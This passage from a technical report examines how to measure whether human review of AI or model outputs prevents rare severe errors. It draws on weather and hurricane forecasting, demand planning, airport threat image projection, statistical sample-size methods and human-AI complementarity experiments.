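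This is good evidence that the forecasters could recognise some of the computer's bad forecasts in advance, because the grouping doesn't depend on the weather that followed. It is weaker evidence that human judgement was responsible. Since 2004, the forecasters had used software to blend several models, and by 2008 they also had reliable access to a highly accurate European one. Some of their large changes may only have replaced a worse model's forecast with a better one's, which software can do too.

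A tougher comparison suggests that this explains much of the gain. Novak and colleagues also compared the human forecasts with the average of a set of European model runs (an ensemble), after software had corrected its systematic errors. For days five to seven, the corrected average predicted maximum temperatures significantly better than the people did.

The results for rain were similar. The main measure was the *threat score*, which is the share of occasions when heavy rain was both forecast and occurred, out of all those when it was forecast or occurred. For an inch of rain within the next day, the forecasters' score was 20% to 40% higher than those of two US models over two decades, and 5% to 15% higher than the European model's from 2008 to 2012. In 2012, however, their score was statistically indistinguishable from that of a corrected ensemble available at about the same time.

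The threat score leaves out correct forecasts of no heavy rain, so a forecaster may be able to raise it by predicting heavy rain too often. To guard against this, Novak and colleagues recalculated the scores after adjusting each forecast's rainfall amounts to match the distribution of observed amounts. The forecasters still did better than the single models at predicting an inch of rain. At three inches, which the study used to represent extreme events, they did better than the European model for the first day but not for the third, and they did not beat the corrected ensemble for either day.

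The large-change result therefore depends on the starting point. Novak and colleagues did not report how changes of 8°F or more would have fared against the best corrected ensemble, and they call for such comparisons. Automatic correction works best on errors that recur, and unusual weather offers few past examples to learn from. People may still have an advantage there, but the averages don't show whether they do.

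### Upward and downward changes to demand forecasts

Companies that forecast sales have a name for this kind of before-and-after comparison. *Forecast value added* is the improvement that people achieve by adjusting the system's forecast, which for accuracy means:

forecast value added = error of the system's forecast − error of the adjusted forecast

Suppose the system predicts sales of 100 units and a planner raises this to 130. If the company sells 120, the error falls from 20 to 10 and the value added is 10. If it sells 110, the error rises from 10 to 20 and the value added is −10. The change helps only if sales exceed 115, the midpoint between the two forecasts, so a planner can be right about the direction and still make the forecast worse.

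*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a 2009 study by Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

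A later reanalysis suggests that the benefit of large changes is less general. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones, but upward changes were more likely to make the forecast worse. An evaluator who grouped changes by size alone would therefore mix large downward changes, which worked best, with upward changes, which often did harm.

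There was only weak evidence that the planners made good use of information the system lacked. Fildes and colleagues found that they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. But the planners' judgement had some value, because correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate.

The formula for squared error shows how this can happen. Suppose planners raise a set of forecasts by 30 units each, and sales then exceed the system's forecasts by 12 units on average. The planners have correctly found products that will sell better than the system forecast, but the improvement in mean squared error is 30 × (24 − 30) = −180, so the error rises by 180. If software cut each increase to 12 units, the mean squared error would fall by 144. An organisation with reviewers like these may do better to scale down their changes than to end the review.

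Selecting cases by outcome would hide the problem. A manager who examined only the products that sold out would miss the unsold stock left by forecasts that were raised too far. Among the sold-out products, every upward change that didn't overshoot demand would have helped, so the manager would conclude that planners should raise their forecasts more often.

### Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

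Most of this evidence predates the current generation of AI weather models. A more recent test comes from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters predict each storm's position and maximum wind speed every six hours. They consult many models before issuing an official forecast, and in 2025 these included AI models for the first time. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compare the 2025 official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model on the same storms and at the same times. These are the average errors, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's second:

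| | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted where storms would go more accurately than the forecasters did, by 18% at three days in the Atlantic and 22% at five days in the Pacific. The forecasters predicted wind speed better in the Pacific and about as well as the model in the Atlantic. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific. Many of those forecasts are for the same few storms, so the small Atlantic difference at five days is weak evidence that either was better.

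DeepMind's AI model continued to predict storm tracks better than the official forecasts in 2026. Up to September 6, its five-day position forecasts were as much as 30% better across the Atlantic and Pacific, while the two were about equal on wind speed, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Preliminary figures in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) show that the model was still ahead on position in both oceans in mid-October. The Atlantic sample was small, with only ten named storms that year, one of which became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). But the model has led over most forecast periods for two years, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

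These figures show that if the center had issued DeepMind's track forecasts unchanged, the average position error would have been lower at most forecast periods. They don't measure review exactly, because the forecasters weren't editing a draft from DeepMind. Part of the difference may be deliberate. Model forecasts can change every few hours, and Lowry explains that the center sacrifices some accuracy to keep its own forecasts steady, because people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps moving. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had much smaller errors than the official one but initially jumped around far more. A loss based only on distance doesn't measure the benefit of steadier forecasts.

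The forecasters' best results come from the storms that strengthened fastest. In *rapid intensification*, a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that the official forecasts detected more of these episodes than any model, including DeepMind's, and had the highest *critical success index*, which is calculated in the same way as the threat score. These results do not by themselves show that people are better than AI when it matters most.

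But the comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly. The index penalises false alarms within those storms but leaves out false alarms for storms that never intensified rapidly. In 2025, for example, the official forecasts had large errors for Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted. A forecaster who predicted rapid intensification for every storm would have an advantage in a comparison like this.

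The forecasters probably do have some skill at foreseeing rapid intensification, since the other evidence suggests they weren't simply exaggerating. In the Atlantic in 2025, their wind forecasts were on average within 2 knots of what happened for the first three days, and too low after that. If they had predicted violent storms indiscriminately, the average would have been too high. To measure how much skill they have, the center could apply a threshold-weighted score to every wind forecast, or compare every occasion when either the official forecast or a model predicted rapid intensification, along with the rest of the season.

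Individual storms are even less reliable as evidence. For Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in 2025, the official wind forecasts had smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead (Reinhart, *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*). For Hurricane Isaias in 2026, DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models initially pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Melissa seems to favour human forecasters and Isaias the AI, but both storms attracted attention because of what happened, and someone could find a storm to support either side.

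Comparing different seasons can mislead as well, because some storms are harder to predict. In 2025, the average error of the official five-day wind forecasts in the Atlantic was 20.4 knots, 50% higher than over the previous five years. This looks like a decline until we compare it with a simple baseline that uses only past storm behaviour and the storm's recent changes. The baseline's error rose by 90%, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore report *skill*, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

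skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

By this measure, the forecasters improved from 32% to 46%. An organisation that compares this year's reviewers with last year's needs a similar adjustment if the AI's outputs have become harder to check.

### When a large change is worth making

A large change to an AI's forecast reduces squared error only if the outcome differs from the forecast, in the direction of the change, by more than half the size of the change on average. Raising forecasts by 8°F, for example, helps only if outcomes are on average more than 4°F above the AI's forecasts. The Weather Prediction Center's forecasters met this condition against a forecast based on a single model. Demand planners seem to have met it when they made large cuts to forecasts, but often didn't when they raised them.

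The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because its errors shrink and reviewers have fewer large ones to find. This probably explains why forecasters who improved on single models could not beat the best corrected ensembles, and why the hurricane center's track forecasts are now less accurate than DeepMind's. Reviewers who learned on an older system may keep making changes sized for its larger errors.

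None of these averages measures how large changes affect the worst errors. To find out, an organisation should take the outputs that reviewers changed a lot and calculate their tail average before and after review. The hurricane center has the data for a similar comparison. It could group its official forecasts by how far they were from DeepMind's track when issued, then compare the largest official and DeepMind errors in each group. If people are still preventing the worst track errors, the evidence is most likely to be in the forecasts furthest from DeepMind's.

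## Finding enough severe errors to measure

Even a fairly chosen set of cases may contain too few severe errors to support a conclusion. The AI in the running example makes a severe error in 1% of its outputs, so a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewer B leaves two severe errors per thousand outputs, so even a random sample of 1,000 outputs reviewed by B would have a 14% chance of containing none.

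### When a sample contains no severe errors

If the true severe-error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no severe errors in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. An evaluator who finds no severe errors in 1,000 outputs can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 outputs without a severe error.

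Small tests of AI models have the same weakness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Measuring a rate precisely takes even more data than finding the first error. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures how common rule-breaking videos are, states that an estimate within 20% of the true rate needs roughly 100 violations. In the running example, an evaluator would need about 10,000 of the AI's outputs to collect 100 severe errors, and about 50,000 of B's reviewed outputs to collect the same number.

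### How many outputs a before-and-after test needs

Finding out whether review lowers the severe-error rate takes fewer outputs, provided the evaluator has both versions of each one. In the before-and-after table, only rescues and reviewer-made errors change the rate. If review had no net effect, the two would be equally likely. The evaluator can use *McNemar's test* to check whether the split between them is too uneven to be luck.

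Suppose the evaluator expects review to rescue 2.5 outputs per thousand and break 0.5. The share of changed outputs that are rescues, π, is then 2.5/3, or 0.833. The evaluator wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and accepts a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. The usual approximation is:

changed outputs needed = [1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(π(1 − π))]² / (π − ½)²

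The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The evaluator needs about 15 changed outputs. Since review changes three outputs per thousand, that requires about 15/0.003 = 5,000 reviewed outputs.

An exact test needs somewhat more outputs, because 15 changed outputs can split in only a few ways. A split of 12 rescues and 3 breaks has a *p-value* of 0.035, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time by luck alone. For 11 and 4, the p-value is 0.118. No split falls between these two, so the test's cut-off is effectively 3.5% instead of 5%, and its power is only 77%. With 17 changed outputs, which would take about 5,700 reviewed outputs, the power is 86%. The number of changed outputs also varies by luck, and allowing for this raises the requirement to about 6,200 reviewed outputs. The free program G*Power can do exact calculations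 of this kind, as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it is too cautious. They prefer the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In one of their examples, 16 cancer patients gained a complete response after further treatment and 6 lost theirs. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035, so the result is significant at the 5% level only under the mid-p test. The mid-p version doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate below 5%, but the rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The evaluator should choose between the tests before seeing the data.

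In the running example, B has eight rescues and no breaks. The exact p-value is 0.008, which is strong evidence that B helps. With eight rescues and four breaks, C has a p-value of 0.39, so the fall in C's severe-error rate could easily be due to chance.

The required sample depends heavily on how often reviewers break sound outputs. If they broke one per thousand instead of 0.5, the evaluator would need about 40 changed outputs, which would mean reviewing 11,500. A pilot too small to measure the breakage rate is therefore a poor basis for planning. Pairing still requires far fewer outputs than comparing separate groups. If the evaluator instead randomly chose which outputs to review and left the rest unreviewed, detecting the same fall from 10 severe errors per thousand to 8 would take about 35,000 outputs in each group.

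To count the outputs where a reviewer removed or introduced a severe error, graders need to check only the ones the reviewer edited, because the rest are unchanged. If the reviewer edited 500 of 5,000 outputs, graders compare the original and edited versions of those 500. They need to grade some of the unedited outputs only to estimate how many severe errors the reviewer missed.

### Sampling risky outputs more often

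An evaluator can estimate the AI's severe-error rate, or how many errors remain after review, with less effort by grading risky outputs more often. The risk score could come from a classifier or from simple facts, such as whether a reply mentions a drug dose. Liu shows that the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the expected error rate.

Suppose there are 10,000 outputs, and a score marks 1,000 of them as high-risk. Severe errors are 36 times as common among these as among the rest, so the evaluator samples them at six times the rate:

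| | High-risk | Low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Severe errors (unknown to the evaluator) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Outputs graded | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Severe errors found | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Weight | 2.5 | 15 | |
| Estimated severe errors | 80 | 15 | 95 |

Each output's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. An output with a 40% chance counts as 2.5 outputs, and one with a 1-in-15 chance counts as 15. The weighted estimate of the severe-error rate is 0.95%, close to the true 1%, whereas 3.3% of the sampled outputs have severe errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) contains a real sample of this kind. An author graded 500 translations from Pali, a classical Indian language, and found major errors in 91. According to the study, these figures don't show how common errors are, because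 the sample deliberately included many doubtful passages.

After weighting, this sample of 1,000 is about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,000. That is a smaller improvement than the number of severe errors suggests, since the evaluator found 33 and would have found about 10 in a random sample of 1,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group. The estimate would have been 80 if the evaluator had found no severe errors there, which would happen about a quarter of the time, and 110 if the evaluator had found two.

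Pinterest uses this approach to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report that adding a risk score to the sampling raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. In a simulation, it also narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated the sample much more on risky posts, but it made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few posts with a tiny chance of selection had very large weights.

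A score trained on past errors may rate a new kind of failure as safe. Weighting can correct for a bad score only if every output has some chance of selection, so Dobi and colleagues ensure that every post does. In their simulation, a much less accurate score left the estimate unbiased but widened the interval by 63%. Liu recommends drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without using the score, partly because people who upload bad videos learn to evade it.

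Risk scores are also less useful for finding errors that reviewers introduce. The scores predict where the AI went wrong, but reviewers introduce errors into sound outputs, most of which look low-risk. Low-risk outputs are sampled less often, so each such error in the sample would have a large weight. It is better to grade every output that the reviewer substantially edited, whatever its risk score.

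A larger or better-weighted sample also doesn't correct mistakes in grading. If graders recognise a share *r* of severe errors and wrongly label a share *f* of other outputs as severe, then:

measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is 0.2%, *r* is 90% and *f* is only 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.28%, and more than a third of the apparent severe errors are false. Dobi and colleagues reverse the formula to correct the estimate, subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by *r* − *f*. Both *r* and *f* have to come from a separate check of the graders, on cases drawn in the same way.

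Researchers can also generate more of an AI model's own failures. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged but devotes more of the sampling to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. These methods measure how often the AI fails, but not how often a person catches the failure.

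### Planting known errors

To find out how often reviewers catch severe errors, an evaluator can plant some. For instance, they could replace a profit figure in the brief about the three companies with last year's and see whether the colleague notices. Because the evaluator knows where every planted error is, a few hundred outputs can be enough. The organisation must remove any planted error that the reviewer misses before anyone uses the output.

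For years, airports have used *threat image projection*, in which software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 1.2 million such images shown to 728 security officers at one European airport. Officers who found more of the projected threats were also more likely to find real weapons and dummy bombs in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle them through security. This is good evidence that seeded errors can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones.

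Measuring individual reviewers' performance takes many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 projected images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, and this took 214 images on average.

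Seeded errors may be too easy to catch. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, security officers judged that 34% of projected images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Buser and colleagues found that officers caught 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of projected threats. As officers improved or became familiar with the images, their scores bunched near the maximum, and by the end of the four years the scores needed 189 images instead of 93 to reach a reliability of 0.7.

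An inflated catch rate can make the estimated number of missed errors much too low. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the seeded errors and find 79 real ones. If the real errors were as easy to catch as the seeded ones, there would be about 88 in total, and reviewers would have missed about 9. But if reviewers actually catch only 79% of real errors, there are 100 in total, and they missed 21.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats that represent what officers need to find. For AI outputs, the best source is probably severe errors that the same AI has made before. The library should include omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM medical benchmark. The reviewer must also be able to detect each error. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested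 AI reviewers, planted errors such as an abstract claiming a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results reported 2.25-fold.

If seeded errors are too common, they change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and one purpose of threat image projection is to make threats less rare. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags had a projected threat. If an organisation seeds errors during a trial and then stops, its reviewers may become less watchful. If it continues, the seeding is part of the safeguard, and the catch rate is for review with seeding.

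Reviewers who know about the test may also try harder. The airport officers knew the software was monitoring them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did not tell participants about the planted errors, but they did warn them that the AI could be wrong. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos alone, then saw the AI's scores and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis.

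The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they disagreed with the altered score. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. Real errors may be harder to catch, because the researchers kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video. The test also measures only whether experts detect errors, not whether they correct them. The experts had already given their own scores, so leaving those scores unchanged could be the right response to a planted error.

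A 10% false-alarm rate matters much more when errors are rare. About a quarter of the scores in this analysis were planted errors, so about 59% of the experts' objections were justified. If only 1% of outputs contained errors, the same catch and false-alarm rates would produce 4.4 correct objections and 99 false alarms per thousand outputs. An evaluator should therefore mix seeded errors with sound outputs and report both rates. Threat image projection at the airport recorded only hits and misses, so Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms.

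### Estimating the errors everyone missed

Planted errors only show how well reviewers find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. To estimate how many real errors remain, an evaluator can have a second person review the same outputs independently and see how much the two sets of findings overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones they catch the second time. Software engineers have long applied this *capture-recapture* method to the defects inspectors find, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts.

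Suppose the first reviewer finds eight severe errors and the second finds six, of which four are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's eight, so we might guess that the second finds half of all severe errors. The total would then be 12. Between them, the reviewers found ten, so two probably remain. In general:

estimated total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors both found

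The Chapman estimate, a version for small samples, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 11.6 here. With so few errors, both estimates are rough.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. This is often false. For example, a set of outputs might contain 20 severe errors, ten obvious and ten invisible to both reviewers. If each reviewer finds eight of the obvious errors, they will have 6.4 in common on average. The estimated total is then 8 × 8 / 6.4 = 10, which leaves out all ten invisible errors.

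Experts do share blind spots. All 12 experts who individually scored a video on cell division accepted its explanation, which placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. EduPanel correctly identified the error. Similarly, both the transcriptionist and the doctor missed the error in the dictated oxycodone prescription.

Using several AI models as extra reviewers may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Graders can also miss the same errors as reviewers, and an error that all of them miss never enters the data.

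It is better if the second reviewer works differently from the first. One could read the brief while the other rebuilt it from the companies' accounts, or one could be a person and the other an AI model that had not produced the output. Even then, it seems safest to treat the estimate as a minimum, as long as someone has checked that the reported errors are real. False alarms raise the estimate, because the other reviewer seldom reports the same ones. If two of the first reviewer's eight errors turned out to be false alarms, the estimated total would fall from 12 to 9.

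### How uncertain a tail average is

The *bootstrap* is the usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a complicated measure. From the 1,000 observed outputs, a computer draws 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the tail average. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare outputs before and after review, the computer must draw both versions of an output together.

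The bootstrap is unreliable when the tail contains only a handful of severe errors. B's worst 1% of outputs include only two, and the bootstrap interval for their average of 24 runs from 5 to 52.5. But by an exact calculation, two severe errors in 1,000 outputs are compatible with a true rate of up to 7.2 per thousand, which would make the tail average about 73. If B had left no severe errors, no bootstrap sample would contain any, and the interval would run from 5 to 5, although by the rule of three the true tail average could be as high as 33.5.

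The bootstrap also can't produce a loss larger than any in the data. Suppose one in every 5,000 of B's reviewed outputs has a loss of 10,000. A sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of these, and in that case the evaluator couldn't tell from the bootstrap interval that the true tail average was about 224 instead of 24. When the data contain so few severe errors, the evaluator should report the number found and an exact interval for their rate. The evaluator can then calculate the tail average at both ends of that interval, using a stated assumption about the largest plausible loss.

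In a weighted sample, a few outputs with large weights can determine the result. Liu found that standard confidence intervals were too narrow when the low-risk group contained few violations, and that sampling this group less made the problem worse. The stratified Wilson interval, which is designed for samples divided into risk groups, worked better for YouTube.

### Outputs from the same reviewer

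All these calculations treat outputs as independent, but one careless reviewer can miss severe errors in hundreds of them. Suppose ten reviewers check 500 outputs each. They prevent an average of two severe errors per thousand outputs, but their long-run rates differ, with a standard deviation of 1.7 per thousand. The 5,000 outputs then provide about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. If 50 reviewers checked 100 outputs each, that figure would rise to about 4,500. If one person reviews all 5,000, the results may not apply to anyone else.

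The evaluator can allow for this with a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole reviewers instead of single outputs, but the method needs a reasonable number of reviewers. Dong and colleagues resampled their 12 videos, since scores for the same video are related, but they acknowledge that 12 is too few for the method to be reliable. So they also repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different video each time, and the main results barely changed. This check shows whether one video or reviewer is responsible for a result, but it doesn't replace a larger sample. The AI can also create clusters. If it repeats one wrong formula in 15 briefs, correcting all of them is closer to one rescue than to 15.

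Before collecting any data, the evaluator should write down the severe level, the tail share, the statistical test, the chance of selecting each output, the unit to resample and when the study will end. Someone who tests the results after every few rescues, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, will find an effect by luck much more than 5% of the time. The evaluator can safely decide in advance to stop after 5,000 outputs, or after 17 changed ones, whatever the results are.

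## What experiments on human-AI complementarity found

Most experiments on human-AI complementarity measure how often people, an AI, and the two together answer correctly, and weight all errors equally. They provide good evidence about average performance, but few could have detected the benefit of a reviewer who changes little but prevents a few disastrous errors.

### The average over 106 experiments

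*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It covers 74 papers reporting 106 experiments, which gave 370 separate comparisons, or *effect sizes*.

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to *Hedges' g* to combine them. *Hedges' g* is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores and corrected for bias. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

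| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
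| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overestimated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies reporting such gains. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever was better alone.

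In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of these experiments resemble review. For an organisation that would otherwise use the AI unreviewed, the relevant finding is that the results depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. AI models have improved greatly since 2023, so the AI is probably better more often now.

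Results differed widely between experiments. In the comparisons with the better of the human or the AI alone, about 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments, not from sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen in any particular workplace.

It is even less informative about severe errors. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, ten of them severely. A severe error has a loss of 100, an ordinary error has a loss of 5, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. One reviewer corrects eight severe errors but introduces 20 ordinary ones. Another corrects 50 ordinary errors but introduces five severe ones.

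| | Accuracy | Severe errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% | 10 | 2,450 |
| Reviewer who corrects severe errors | 68.8% | 2 | 1,750 |
| Reviewer who corrects ordinary errors | 74.5% | 15 | 2,700 |

If an experiment measured only accuracy, its results would wrongly suggest that the reviewer who removed 80% of the severe errors made the AI's output worse, and that the reviewer who added five severe errors made it better. Pooling a hundred such experiments would not fix this. Converting the results to *g* makes the problem harder to notice, because *g* expresses differences in standard deviations rather than in harm.

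Many of the experiments were also too small to catch rare severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 different images. If an AI made severe errors on 1% of images, a set of 15 would have an 86% chance of including none of those errors.

The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that review is useless. Vaccaro and colleagues write that including people may be desirable even when the AI is more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of rare but very severe errors. They recommend measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. The pooled results don't show that people in these experiments prevented severe errors, because nobody can tell from accuracy whether they did.

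### Where people are right and the AI is wrong

Researchers can learn more by recording the person's and the AI's answers to the same questions. Shi and colleagues did this for 3,957 items from eight datasets, chosen to resemble the work of overseeing an AI. Some items were about whether an AI was being deceptive or a robot's plan was unsafe, and others tested facts, reasoning or judgements about bias. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, and took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer.

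People working without help were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items people were right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5% Sonnet was right and people were wrong. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either had it would have been right on 78.0%. Results with Google's model Gemini were similar, and picking this way would have reached 76.6%.

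People also complemented an AI model better than a second model did. On items set aside for testing, someone who always picked the better of two answers would have been right 78% to 79% of the time when choosing between a person and either Sonnet or Gemini, and 75% of the time when choosing between the two models. The two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's.

Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of AI help. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Others used a system in which Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often the human answer would have corrected the model's error and how often it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The shares for people with help are calculated from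 the reported accuracies.

| | Model's error corrected | Model's right answer replaced | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 7.1% | 10.7% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 13.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 8.0% | 6.9% | 64.5% |

With the AI's help, people corrected far fewer of its errors. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong. Overall accuracy changed little because people also became more accurate on the items the AI got right, by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

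People using Gemini's subtasks were about one point more accurate than Gemini alone because they replaced fewer right answers. Whether this benefit makes up for the lost corrections depends on how bad the errors were on each side, but Shi and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong. The AI errors that people stopped correcting could all be trivial, or they could include the most dangerous ones.

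The results for robots' plans are the most relevant here, because approving an unsafe plan is usually worse than rejecting a safe one. People misjudged 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's candidate answers, and 15.1% with Gemini's subtasks, although both kinds of help made them more accurate on safe plans. Evaluators should worry about this pattern, but only 11 people supplied the unassisted answers for this dataset, so a few unusually careful raters could explain much of the difference.

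Besides the doubt about random assignment, the results need caution because the AI answers used for comparison came from separate runs, not from the help that each person saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web in those separate runs but not when helping people. This difference may partly explain why Sonnet's candidate answers reduced people's accuracy by 26.3 points on one of those datasets.

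The study also could not have measured how well people catch rare errors, because the researchers chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. People reviewing an AI that is wrong a third of the time see errors often. A reviewer in the running example would see a severe error only once in a hundred outputs, and people may be less watchful when errors are that rare. Shi and colleagues could still use their data to study severity by grading how severe each of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors was and checking which ones people corrected.

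### Rescuable errors and actual rescues

The share of outputs that people would correct can differ widely from the 12.7%, as an earlier experiment shows. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with the model GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and people on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items.

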